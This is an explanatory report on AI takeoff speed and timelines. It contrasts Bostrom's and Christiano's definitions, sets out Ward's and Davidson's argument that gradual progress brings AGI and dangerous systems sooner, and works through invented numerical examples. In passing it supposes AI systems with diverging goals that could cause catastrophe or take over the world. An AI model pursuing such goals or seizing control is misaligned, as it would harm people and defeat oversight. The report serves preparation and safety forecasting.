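# Slow AI takeoff, earlier arrival and the time left to prepare

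## What slow takeoff, timelines and preparation time mean

AI takeoff is the transition from AI systems that matter somewhat to ones that far exceed humans. Researchers have disagreed about its speed since at least 2007, and people commonly assume that a slow takeoff gives the world more time to prepare. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), for example, says that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place, and that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, teaches much the same in its textbook. Policy proposals rely on a similar idea. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence to 2040 so that the world is ready for it.

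That plan would deliberately move a date, and a later date leaves more time to prepare. But many researchers call a takeoff slow simply because progress comes in small steps, and a slow takeoff in that sense can leave less time. Companies get AI that is nearly as good as a skilled human, and start using it, well before they get AI that is fully as good. The nearly-as-good AI speeds up AI research, and its profits bring in more money and researchers, which speed up the research further. If the amount of research still needed is the same either way, the strongest systems arrive sooner than they would have if AI had stayed nearly useless until some last threshold. Dangerous systems also arrive sooner, which leaves fewer years from today to prepare for them.

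A slow takeoff with an earlier arrival sounds like a contradiction largely because people use "slow" to mean several different things. They also differ over which systems they are timing.

### The systems, and the time before them

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work as well as a skilled human. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive work. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Transformative AI may arrive before AGI, since a system could remake large parts of the economy while failing at some things a competent office worker does easily.

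Usage in the field is looser than this. OpenAI's short definition of AGI, systems "generally smarter than humans", already leans towards superintelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's strongest sense of superintelligence is an intellect vastly greater than all of present humanity's combined. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, provided people use it wherever it is profitable. With growth at about 3% a year, that means about 30%.

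These choices affect any claim about takeoff speed. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a mild version of it in mind. Someone who measures takeoff from a weaker system will report a longer takeoff, even if they agree with everyone else about what happens in each year.

The most important milestone for preparation may be the first dangerous system, meaning the first AI able to cause a catastrophe if someone misuses it or if its goals diverge from its makers' intentions. It need not be AGI, because a system that is mediocre at most jobs could still be dangerously good at, for example, breaking into computer networks. The preparation window is the time in which safety research and governance can still affect the outcome. It ends at the point of no return, which can come before the catastrophe itself. The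 window consists of early time, before the first dangerous system exists, and late time, between that system and AGI. A longer takeoff might add late time but reduce early time, so "more time" is ambiguous unless the period is specified.

### When it comes, how long it lasts, how smoothly it goes

In this field, "timelines" refers to how many years from now a named level of AI will exist. The length of takeoff is the time from one level to another, for example from AGI to superintelligence. Smoothness describes whether AI improves by many small steps or a few large jumps. "Slow takeoff" can suggest a late arrival, a long takeoff or a smooth path. These can occur separately, though listeners tend to assume that they go together.

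A smooth takeoff can take less than a year. A commenter on Raemon's *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, gave a hypothetical example in which training a superintelligence takes 10³⁴ arithmetic operations and training an early transformative AI takes 3 × 10³³. Both figures are so large that timelines are long, but they differ by a factor of only 3.3. The researcher Tom Davidson, in his slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, estimated that the computing used in the largest training runs had grown about fourfold a year over the previous decade. At that pace, the gap closes in ten or eleven months without any jump. The commenter thought a smooth, short takeoff quite likely, with superintelligence before 2029, and added that the same forecast made in 2000 would have counted as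 long timelines.

Gradual progress can also start late. For example, a person can expect AGI to develop gradually between 2150 and 2200. *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*, a 2022 post that sets out the argument for earlier arrival, attributes this kind of view to the belief that each small improvement in AI is hard to get, which would make the path both gradual and long.

A sudden takeoff could also come soon. Some people expect this because they think the level of ability that sets off explosive growth is low. They expect AI to cross it before businesses have adopted the weaker systems.

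A path made of jumps can also take decades. If a landlord raises the rent only every fifth year, the rent changes in jumps but may still take twenty years to double. AI research would follow the same pattern if it depended on a handful of large discoveries made years apart.

### Bostrom's clock and Christiano's test

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines takeoff speed by the time between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. A fast takeoff takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries. Matthew Barnett reports in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) that Bostrom thought a slow takeoff would let governments react and let developers test stronger systems step by step. The common assumption that a slow takeoff leaves more time to prepare is nearly true by definition here, at least for the years after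 human-level AI arrives.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. (Similarly, in a slow takeoff, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.) He expected a slow takeoff because he thought weaker systems would transform the world before powerful AGI arrived.

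The test is easier to picture in terms of growth rates. An economy that doubles in *n* years grows by an average of 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year. That is about 9% for an eight-year doubling, 19% for four years, 41% for two years and 100% for one year. At 3% a year, doubling takes about 23 years, so Christiano's "slow" takeoff includes four years in which growth averages more than six times that rate. In his description of a fast takeoff, quoted in a debate over the post (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. At 3,000%, output doubles about every ten weeks.

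The four-year doubling has to be complete before the one-year doubling begins. Otherwise every growing economy would meet the definition, since any four-year period containing the one-year doubling would itself show a doubling.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the test to estimates of world output going back to prehistory and found only two apparent failures. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without having doubled in any earlier span of 4,000 years, and it probably also broke the pattern between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming. Records for both periods are sparse. On these figures the industrial revolution counts as slow, so a slow takeoff can still involve great upheaval.

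The two definitions classify some ordinary cases differently. Suppose the economy grows normally until some year, doubles over the next four years, and then doubles again in one. These five years count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test but a moderate one by Bostrom's, though the comparison is rough because Bostrom starts counting only at human-level AI. Neither definition includes a date, so the five years could begin in 2027 or in 2127. Barnett also points out that output may never double within a year, a possibility that a choice between slow and fast leaves out. He calls this "no takeoff".

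Even a slowdown that governments impose might not feel slow. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a 2026 summary of Kokotajlo's proposal for about a decade of more careful development, says GDP could still double every year during that period. Ten years of such growth would multiply output about a thousandfold.

### What AI can do and what it does to the economy

Christiano's test measures output, so it detects AI only once people have put it to use. Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, which is how quickly AI improves around the human level, from impact takeoff, which is how quickly its effect on the world grows. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), he notes that impact takeoff depends much more than capabilities takeoff on deployment decisions and on bottlenecks elsewhere.

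Davidson's own model measures takeoff by capability, as the time from AI that could automate 20% of the tasks in the economy, weighted by their share of output, to AI that could automate all of them. That time depends on how much more "effective compute" the stronger AI needs and how fast developers add it. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His middle guess is a gap of 3.5 factors of ten, crossed at 1.3 factors a year, which takes about three years. A gap of one factor of ten crossed at two a year takes six months. His conservative case, a gap of eight factors crossed at half a factor a year, takes sixteen years. The model has no jumps, so the six-month result is another short, smooth takeoff. It also assumes no lag between developing an AI and deploying it, but in practice a lag is likely to separate capability from impact.

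AI's capabilities and its effects on the world have diverged before. OpenAI noted in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that daily life went on when computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, and it called the gap between what AI could do and how most people were using it "immense". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, argued in his 2021 exchange with Christiano that an AI that designed a vaccine in an hour would change little, because people could already design one in a day and the rest of the delay was bureaucracy. He expects world output to stay on trend until very near the end, and then to stop mattering because everyone is dead. On that view, capability could rise for years without showing up in the growth figures.

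A long gap between AGI's arrival and its impact can also be reassuring. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect AGI soon but think takeoff, in the sense of impact, will be very slow or never happen. Cotra's own "slow" takeoff is far quicker, with automated science leading to a science-fiction world within years. A fast takeoff would do this in months or less.

Kokotajlo concludes that GDP is an overrated measure of both timelines and takeoff. He would rather track factors that directly affect safety, such as whether minor disasters give warning and how many rival AI projects there are. The 2022 post on gradual takeoff suggests simply replacing world output with AI capabilities in Christiano's test. That gets closer to what preparation depends on, since a system can be dangerous before it shows up in GDP statistics. However, there is no agreed unit for measuring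 when capability has doubled, as there is with dollars for output.

### The dispute over the word "slow"

In 2024 Raemon complained that people will predictably misread "slow takeoff" as meaning "later". Raemon had long read it that way, and traced part of the confusion to Christiano, who popularised the term and expected takeoff to be both smoother and later. Raemon weakly expected powerful AI to arrive sooner, on average, in a smooth takeoff, because AI would contribute to AI research throughout. Raemon thought the term had already caused a lot of wasted argument, expected it to mislead policymakers next, and offered to bet that it would have real consequences.

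A later review of Raemon's post partly supports this. The reviewer had understood slow takeoff as grounds for optimism, "because there's time to fix things" while AI gradually gets stronger. Unlike Raemon, however, the reviewer took "fast" to describe the slope of a curve, and saw that difference as another reason to find clearer terms. A sudden takeoff does have the steeper slope, but it can still reach a given level of capability later than a gradual one. If the graphs of the two takeoffs in Scott Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* (2023) are overlaid, the "slow" line is higher at every point. Both readings of the word fit the same graphs, but a minister who asks about takeoff usually wants to know how soon it will happen, and hears "slow" as an answer to that question.

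Raemon proposed "smooth" and "sharp", would have accepted "soft" and "hard", and rejected "continuous" and "discontinuous" as too long for people to keep using. The 2022 post had already suggested "gradual" and "sudden". One commenter objected that "smooth" and "gradual" still sound as though ordinary people would have time to notice events and keep control of them. Another thought any pair of words was too crude, because "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. That commenter prefers to give the time between two specific events, for instance from when senior officials grasp what is coming to the arrival of the first AI systems that could take over the world if they tried.

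From here on, this report describes takeoffs as "gradual" or "sudden". In a gradual takeoff, AI systems slightly weaker than the strongest ones, and almost as useful, arrive well before them. In a sudden takeoff, AI has little impact until it passes a threshold. Neither word implies a date, and any claim about length needs to give a number of years and specify the start and end.

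## The argument that gradual progress brings powerful AI sooner

Christiano's 2018 post *Takeoff speeds*, which proposed the four-year doubling test, has a section titled "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Christiano thought the main disagreement about takeoff concerned the years before superintelligence, not what a superintelligent AI would do once it existed. People who expected a sudden takeoff pictured superintelligence arriving in a world much like that of 2018. Christiano expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then, so on his view AI has a larger effect, and sooner.

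The argument rests on two claims. The first is that before people build any very powerful AI, they will build a slightly worse version, because it is easier to build. The second is that the slightly worse version would do almost as much for economic growth and military strength. Christiano thought most technologies had followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He suggested, for example, that AI able to push growth to 50% a year would come before AI able to push it to 100%, probably by years rather than months or decades.

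He agreed that a slow takeoff would give people some warning, but he expected it to take only a few years. The world would change so quickly in that time that people who had not prepared could easily fail.

In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky disputed the claim that a slightly worse system has almost as much effect. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology" but far less than 10% of humanity's impact. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. The slightly worse version may also exist only briefly. He pointed out that someone had an almost critical nuclear pile only an hour before the first critical one.

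If Yudkowsky is right about this, the world is on the sudden path, and AI will do little to hasten its own development until late. That is an argument about which path the world is on. Someone can accept it and still agree that AGI would come earlier if the path were gradual. (Yudkowsky also objected to the word "sooner", since the answer depends on which date the comparison starts from.)

### Three ways useful AI speeds up research

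Christiano's heading is about AI's effect on the world. Getting from there to an earlier date for AGI takes another step, which Francis Rhys Ward (2022), in *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*, set out explicitly. Ward published the post on LessWrong in April 2022 as *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*, and lengthened the title after a commenter called it "very misleading". The argument has three premises:

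1. Reaching AGI takes a certain amount of research, and the amount is the same on both paths.
2. On the gradual path, AI becomes useful well before AGI. On the sudden path, it stays nearly useless until some threshold.
3. Useful AI speeds up AI research.

Research therefore goes faster and finishes earlier on the gradual path. The third premise contains most of the argument's content, and Ward gives three mechanisms for it.

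Gradual progress brings powerful AI sooner most directly by letting AI do some of the research. This effect is probably also the quickest to appear. Developers can put an improved system to work on its successor almost immediately, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

Useful AI also attracts money, talent and chips. In 2023, investment had plenty of room to grow. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* estimated that AI able to automate 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. World output was around $100 trillion, about half of it went to workers, and 20% of that half is $10 trillion. Spending on research into AI software and computer hardware was roughly $120 billion a year, so the potential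 gain was about eighty times the investment.

However, the link between usefulness and money is looser than the argument implies. Scott Alexander notes in his account of the same model that investors may fund AI because of an impressive demonstration. In that case funding could also surge on the sudden path before AI was useful, and the two paths would differ less. Useful AI might also fail to bring in money. One commenter on Ward's post imagined a laboratory making such fast progress that it never stops to sell its current model, because a better one is always months away. Davidson thinks such a leading laboratory would still collect the easiest profits, and that competitors might specialise in serving the wider economy.

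Finally, automation frees people from other jobs to work on AI. Ward includes overseers and producers of training data as well as researchers and engineers. This is likely to be the slowest of the three to help research itself. New recruits may take years to contribute at the frontier, particularly in hardware. Doubling the number of researchers also less than doubles the rate of progress, since they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others. Displaced office workers could start checking AI outputs much sooner, though it is unclear how much that would speed up progress.

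The mechanisms also reinforce one another. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which produce better AI. Research feedback is the combined effect of these mechanisms.

### Equal areas under two curves

Ward illustrates the argument with a graph, crediting Rob Kirk. The horizontal axis is time and the vertical axis is the speed of AI research, so the area under the line from today until AGI arrives is the total amount of research done. Both paths need the same total, so the two areas must be equal. The line climbs on the gradual path, so it reaches the required area sooner than on the sudden path, where it stays low and flat for a long time. Similarly, if two cars set off at the same speed to cover the same distance and only one accelerates, that one arrives first.

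Ward says the picture works only "in some very loose sense". One reason for care is that the vertical axis has to show research speed, whereas takeoff graphs usually show AI capability or world output. The area under those lines does not measure anything that both paths need in equal amounts.

With the right axis, though, the result does not require exponential growth or any other particular curve. If both paths need the same amount of research, and research on the gradual path is never slower and at some point faster, then AGI arrives earlier on the gradual path. How much earlier depends on the size and timing of the speed-up.

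### A worked example

An invented example shows how the dates can move. Its numbers are purely illustrative, and none of them is a forecast.

Suppose AGI needs 20 units of research, where one unit is what the field gets done in a year at today's speed. On the sudden path, research continues at 1 unit a year. The systems developers build along the way are too limited to do much good or harm. In year 20 developers reach AGI, and the first dangerous system arrives at the same time.

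On the gradual path, AI improves in small steps and is already capable of causing a catastrophe after 12 units of research. AI also speeds up research. After *t* years, research runs at *e*^(*gt*) units a year, where *g* is the combined strength of all the research feedback. If *g* is 0.1, research gets about 10% faster every year.

The research done by year *T* is the area under this curve, which is (*e*^(*gT*) − 1)/*g*. Setting that equal to *n* units and solving for *T* gives the time that *n* units take:

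*T* = ln(1 + *gn*)/*g*

When *g* is zero, research stays at 1 unit a year, so *n* units take *n* years. The value of *n* is 12 for the first dangerous system and 20 for AGI.

| Path (invented illustration) | Research feedback, *g* | First dangerous system | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | none | year 20 | year 20 |
| Gradual | 0 | year 12 | year 20 |
| Gradual | 0.02 | year 10.8 | year 16.8 |
| Gradual | 0.1 | year 7.9 | year 11.0 |

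Gradual progress alone brings the first dangerous system forward from year 20 to year 12, even when AI contributes nothing to research, but it does not change the date of AGI. AGI arrives earlier only if AI speeds up research, in year 16.8 if that feedback is weak and year 11.0 if it is strong.

People who argue about takeoff often conflate these effects, but a reason to doubt one may not be a reason to doubt the other. Someone who thinks AI will never be much help to AI researchers should reject the claim that a gradual path brings AGI sooner, but could still expect a gradual path to bring danger sooner. With *g* at 0.1, the first dangerous system arrives 12.1 years earlier than on the sudden path, and smoothness accounts for 8 of those years.

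The 8-year figure depends on where the danger starts. If a system had to be 18 units along before it could cause a catastrophe, smooth progress would bring the first dangerous system forward by only 2 years. The example assumes that the danger starts early, so a reader who thinks dangerous AI and AGI are nearly the same thing should expect smooth progress to have little effect.

The formula also implies that after *n* units, research runs at 1 + *gn* times its original speed. With weak feedback, research is only 24% faster when the first dangerous system arrives and 40% faster when AGI does, yet AGI comes more than three years early. A speed-up that would look modest in any one year adds up over a long project. With strong feedback, research runs at 2.2 times its original speed by the first dangerous system and 3 times by AGI.

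Most of the acceleration comes late. Strong feedback cuts the time for the first 12 units by about a third, from 12 years to 7.9, and the time for the last 8 units by about three fifths, from 8 years to 3.1. Alexander similarly describes a gradual takeoff in which the early stages take slightly less time than people would naively expect and the later ones much less.

### When extra resources cannot speed things up

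A commenter on Ward's post objected that, even if AGI is equally difficult on both paths, the gradual one will not be quicker if developers on the sudden path already have all the resources they can use effectively. For example, more money will not help if the field already employs everyone who could usefully contribute and has bought every chip that factories can make.

In the example, full saturation sets *g* to zero. AGI then arrives in year 20 on both paths, so the objection succeeds against the claim about AGI. But the first dangerous system still arrives in year 12 on the gradual path, because the 8 years that come from smoothness do not depend on extra resources.

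A field might have no use for another billion dollars while its researchers still spend most of their week on work that AI could do faster. To remove research feedback altogether, something would have to hold up AI labour as well, most obviously training runs or chip manufacturing. In Alexander's description of the sceptical view, the first few thousand AI researchers do everything that can be done without a new training run or chip factory, and the rest have nothing to do until the run finishes and the factory opens. Software development would then go only a little faster.

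That sceptical case still includes some feedback, so it corresponds to a low value of *g* rather than zero. Investment is also unlikely to be completely saturated on the sudden path, where AI has earned very little, because investors would have to have funded the field to its limit on expectations alone. That could happen, but the objection is more a limit on the size of the speed-up, which has to be measured, than a reason to expect none.

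### Davidson's model of 2023

The example reduces everything to one number, while Davidson's model represents the feedback in far more detail. He published it in January 2023 as a draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Its dates are now mainly of historical interest, but its account of how takeoff relates to timelines is still the fullest treatment of the argument.

Davidson started from Bio Anchors, an earlier Open Philanthropy forecast. It estimated how much computing it would take to train AGI with 2020 algorithms, and then when developers could afford it, given better algorithms and larger training runs. The forecast assumed that algorithms and hardware would both improve at steady exponential rates, regardless of any contribution from AI itself.

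Davidson made two main changes. First, he let progress in software and hardware depend on research spending, using standard economic growth models in which each improvement takes more effort than the last. Spending rises as AGI approaches, so progress speeds up. Second, he let AI do part of the research before AGI exists. These changes correspond roughly to Ward's points about money and about AI doing research.

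Takeoff in the model runs from 20% automation to 100%. A task counts towards these percentages once automating it would be profitable and take less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. The summary of the report from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) puts the gap between the two levels at a factor of about 10,000 in effective compute, slightly wider than the earlier middle guess, and the median takeoff at three years again.

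Davidson cautiously assumed that AI would have automated 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research by the start of that period, speeding research up by a factor of about 1.3. A more aggressive assumption, 40% of tasks, gave a factor of about 1.8. He thought there was about a 15% chance that the true effect would be below this range and a 30% chance that it would be above it.

Simple arithmetic roughly reproduces both figures. If AI takes over a fifth of the work at no cost, and the staff divide the rest among themselves, they finish the whole job 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as fast. If AI takes over two fifths, the factor is 1/0.6, or 1.67. The same arithmetic explains why the gains grow so quickly later on. Going from 80% to 90% automation doubles the speed because it halves the work left for people.

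In the simulations, automation shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5. Because the speed-up starts between 1.3 and 1.8 but averages about 2.5, it must become much stronger before takeoff ends. In the invented example, strong feedback shortens the stretch from 12 to 20 units by about the same factor, but research is already at 2.2 times its original speed when that stretch begins.

Davidson concluded, "Holding AGI difficulty fixed, slower takeoff → earlier AGI timelines". He uses "slower takeoff" to mean a larger gap in difficulty between AGI and the first AI that substantially speeds up research. If the difficulty of AGI is fixed, the gap can be larger only if the earlier AI is easier to build. Developers then build that AI sooner, so it has more time to speed up research.

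When he adjusted the model to make takeoff two years shorter, AI at the 100% level arrived three years later. This implies that AI at the 20% level, which marks the start of takeoff, arrived five years later. Conversely, a takeoff that lasts two years longer would begin about five years sooner and end about three years sooner. A government that wanted to prepare before takeoff began would then have about five years less to do so, even though takeoff itself would be slower.

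Davidson did not think his own probabilities were robust. If AGI arrived by 2100, he gave about a 50% chance that takeoff would last less than three years, 25% that it would last less than one, and 20% that it would last more than ten. The trade-off between takeoff and timelines also comes from a model with many uncertain parameters. Alexander counted sixteen main ones and fifty additional ones. He found that most changes to them moved the dates without removing the acceleration. Extreme assumptions about bottlenecks, or about how badly research divides among many workers, did remove it. So did the model's own "conservative" settings, even when he returned those two parameters to their usual values.

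Some of the model's inputs soon became outdated. It put human-level AI at about 2043 and assumed investors would recognize AI's importance around 2034. Alexander, writing later in 2023, already thought 2034 was far too late. The dates matter less for this argument than the trade-off, because the trade-off compares two versions of the same model and an error in the starting year affects both.

### What later models find

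The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released at the end of December 2025, forecasts both the full automation of coding and the arrival of superintelligence. It puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, which was behind its AI 2027 scenario. Much of the difference comes from assuming smaller research speed-ups before full automation, which corresponds to a lower *g* in the invented example. The revision shows how much a forecast can depend on early research feedback, though not whether the lower estimate is correct.

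Other inputs matter at least as much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR complains that a single setting in the larger model could move the predicted automation of coding from 2028 to 2049. That setting determines whether AI "time horizons" grow faster than exponentially. A time horizon, METR's own measure of progress, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate. METR thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to settle the question, and would rather rely on estimates of how much AI speeds researchers up.

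Both models also leave out part of Ward's argument. METR notes that neither tracks how AI's effects on the wider economy feed back into AI progress, unlike GATE, a model from the research group Epoch. For example, a bank that automates its back office and spends the savings on more AI does not speed up AI progress in either model. Other things being equal, this omission would make both models underestimate the difference between a gradual and a sudden path.

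In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether a narrower kind of feedback could sustain itself. The model holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed, so only better software can speed up research. Tadepalli separates improvements in capability from improvements in efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing.

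AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do both have to improve fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient but cannot take on new tasks, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. Developers who give AI new tasks without making it more efficient have to spread the same chips more thinly. An intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating under its own power, requires each doubling of cumulative research to produce more than one further doubling on both measures.

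Tadepalli estimates about 3.45 doublings for capability, meaning here the amount of research that the remaining human-only tasks would allow if AI labour were unlimited. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, which is barely enough. The 95% ranges are wide, at 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out the possibility that a shortage of computing for training or experiments holds research back.

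Gradual progress can bring AGI earlier without anything close to an explosion. In the invented example, research speed grows by the same percentage every year, which happens when returns are exactly one. If returns were higher, the percentage would rise and AGI would arrive even sooner. If they were lower, the percentage would shrink over time, but research would still go faster than it would without AI, and AGI would still arrive before year 20. So in most of the simulations where software feedback fails to sustain itself, a gradual path still brings AGI forward, but by less. The effect would disappear completely only if AI added almost nothing to research until it could do nearly all of it, which is close to the definition of the sudden path.

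## Choosing what to hold fixed in the comparison

If both paths need the same amount of research, AGI comes sooner on the gradual one. But one could just as well hold a date fixed instead, and then the answer changes. Yudkowsky and Christiano ran into this problem at the start of their 2021 debate.

Christiano wrote that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous. He said people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from today. In his view, the effects are early only relative to when superintelligence comes within reach, which "is not a fixed point in time" and depends on what a person believes about how intelligence scales. On the graph Yudkowsky thought correct, the slow line starts to rise a little before the fast line peaks, climbs gently, and reaches its high point later.

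Christiano never answered this directly in the debate. He came closest when he described takeoff by events rather than dates. In each field, he expected AI to become gradually more useful until its output was comparable to that of people. He would estimate the time from that crossover to takeoff by asking how long AI takes to double its impact, and he guessed about a year rather than weeks. For AI research, his marker was when AI doubles the whole field's rate of progress. The next doubling might take six months, and the one after that three.

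The rest of the sequence would be the same whether that crossover came in 2030 or 2060. Christiano's markers therefore describe a takeoff without dating it, and they don't address Yudkowsky's complaint about calendar time.

Dates did matter to Christiano's forecast, though. Yudkowsky asked whether the forecast would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano said that if this meant a Dyson sphere (a vast structure that captures a star's energy), and not just that things felt crazy, he would have been wrong and some of his important assumptions would have failed.

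The two also disagreed about self-driving cars. Yudkowsky imagined a company building an AI that could drive a car properly, then ending the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car. Christiano thought self-driving cars would very likely be in wide use by then. Yudkowsky agreed that this was "a general timeline difference", so part of their apparent disagreement about sudden progress was about when it would happen.

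### The worked example with three fixed points

The invented example can reproduce each of these positions. It still uses illustrative numbers, with *g* at 0.1 and the first dangerous system and AGI both arriving in year 20 on the sudden path. To make the two paths match on a date instead of on the research requirement, we can shift the whole gradual path later, as if researchers first had to do some years of extra groundwork at today's speed.

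| What both paths share (invented illustration) | First dangerous system, gradual path | AGI, gradual path | Change in time before first dangerous system | Change in time before AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research requirement | year 7.9 | year 11.0 | −12.1 years | −9.0 years |
| Date of AGI | year 16.9 | year 20 | −3.1 years | 0 |
| Date of first dangerous system | year 20 | year 23.1 | 0 | +3.1 years |

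Depending on what is held fixed, gradual progress brings AGI nine years sooner, leaves its date unchanged, or delays it by three years. The first dangerous system comes 3.1 years before AGI in every row, because changing the fixed point only shifts the whole path earlier or later.

Ward's argument works only if both paths require the same amount of research. Christiano's remark about a larger impact, sooner, requires only that AGI arrive on the same date on both paths. In that case, people on the gradual path have already lived with powerful AI for three years when AGI arrives, and Yudkowsky conceded that much. Yudkowsky's own graph falls between the last two rows. For example, the first dangerous system might arrive in year 19 and AGI in year 22.1.

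Anyone who gives both paths the same date for AGI, or for the first dangerous system, assumes, perhaps without noticing, that AGI is roughly one and a half times as hard to reach in the gradual world. Matching the AGI dates means delaying the gradual path by nine years, which adds nine units of groundwork, so AGI takes 29 units of research on that path and 20 on the sudden one. Matching the dates of the first dangerous system raises the gradual total to about 32.

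The groundwork could also be spread along the path instead of coming first. Reaching AGI in year 20 would then take 64 units, because research speeds up throughout. If the first dangerous system still came three fifths of the way along, it would arrive in year 15.8. That differs from the date in the table by about a year, which is much less than the effect of choosing a different row.

Some people have good reason to think AGI would be harder to build in the gradual world. Yudkowsky took the step from chimpanzees to humans as evidence that a small change in design can bring ability in many fields at once. If AI is like that, developers might stumble on general intelligence without much research and without building many useful systems along the way. If we hold the required research fixed, we have to imagine a gradual world in which AGI is just as easy to build, and Yudkowsky could reasonably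 doubt that there is one.

Holding the research requirement fixed suits someone who has some idea of how much work remains but does not know whether useful systems will come early. Someone who has estimated the compute needed to train AGI is in roughly that position. If they then learn only that weaker AI is already a great help to researchers, they should expect AGI sooner.

### What "all else being equal" leaves open

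Ward's post originally claimed that gradual takeoff implies shorter timelines "all else being equal". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected that any two scenarios with different takeoffs will differ in many other ways, so it is unclear which differences the phrase rules out. He asked whether Ward meant to hold fixed total research effort, total human research effort, or the criteria people use to allocate resources.

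In the example, the date AGI arrives on the gradual path depends on what is held fixed. If people and AI together do the same amount of research every year on both paths, AGI arrives in year 20 on both. If only the human effort is the same, AI's own labour still speeds up research, but the money and recruits that AI attracts do not count. If that labour supplies half the feedback, so that *g* is 0.05, AGI arrives in year 13.9. If investors instead follow the same rule on both paths, such as spending in proportion to expected profits, they spend more where AI is already profitable. The full feedback then applies, and AGI arrives in year 11.0.

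Byrnes preferred "holding AGI difficulty fixed", and Ward adopted that condition. Another commenter thought the revised claim meant that, for any given difficulty, faster growth before takeoff leads to shorter timelines. Someone replied that this was almost trivial, and suggested that the original claim had seemed deep because it shifted between a trivial reading and a more interesting one that may be false.

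That is a fair criticism of the equal-area picture taken alone. Better wording cannot show whether AI substantially speeds up research before AGI.

#### Two starting points, opposite answers

One commenter argued that fixing AGI's difficulty is still not enough, and gave two ways to begin the comparison.

The commenter first supposes that AGI would arrive in the same year, *Y*, on both paths. But on the gradual path, weaker AI systems speed up research, so AGI should arrive earlier, say in year 0.5*Y*. If *Y* is 20, AGI arrives in year 10 on the gradual path and year 20 on the sudden one.

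The commenter then supposes that AI half as difficult to build as AGI would arrive in year *Y* on both paths. AGI also arrives in year *Y* on the sudden path, but not until year 1.5*Y* on the gradual one. Allowing for faster research moves the halfway system to 0.5*Y* and AGI to 1.25*Y*. If *Y* is again 20, AGI arrives in year 25 on the gradual path, five years later than on the sudden one.

Oddly, in these last figures, faster research lengthens the final stretch from the halfway system to AGI. On the gradual path, that stretch takes 10 years without the speed-up (year 20 to year 30) and 15 years with it (year 10 to year 25). If it had stayed at 10 years, both paths would have reached AGI in the same year. However, the commenter's conclusion holds if the speed-up is weaker. If the speed-up moves the halfway system from year 20 to year 18 and AGI from year 30 to year 26, the final stretch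 shrinks to 8 years, and AGI still arrives six years later than on the sudden path.

The disagreement is about what "difficulty" means. The commenter's halfway comparison treats it as a level of ability. In this comparison, the same research by year *Y*, before any speed-up, produces AGI on the sudden path but only a halfway system on the gradual one, so AGI needs more research on the gradual path. If "difficulty" means how much research AGI requires, the halfway comparison violates the condition it was supposed to test.

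#### AGI tomorrow

Stefan Schubert, another commenter, proposed an extreme counterexample in which a sudden takeoff produces AGI tomorrow. A gradual takeoff could not produce AGI that soon, so in this case it does not imply shorter timelines.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that Schubert was comparing two different difficulties, because people already know enough to build AGI in the sudden case but not in the gradual case, which is part of why takeoff will be gradual. Ward agreed with Shah.

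Even if AGI is one day's research away, the formula technically still gives an earlier arrival, since research feedback in the example brings AGI forward by about twelve seconds. But a gradual takeoff is impossible in Schubert's case, because it needs useful, weaker systems to come well before AGI, and one day leaves no time for them. Despite the title, Ward's claim therefore cannot apply to "every choice of AGI difficulty", only to those that leave enough research for a gradual takeoff to be possible.

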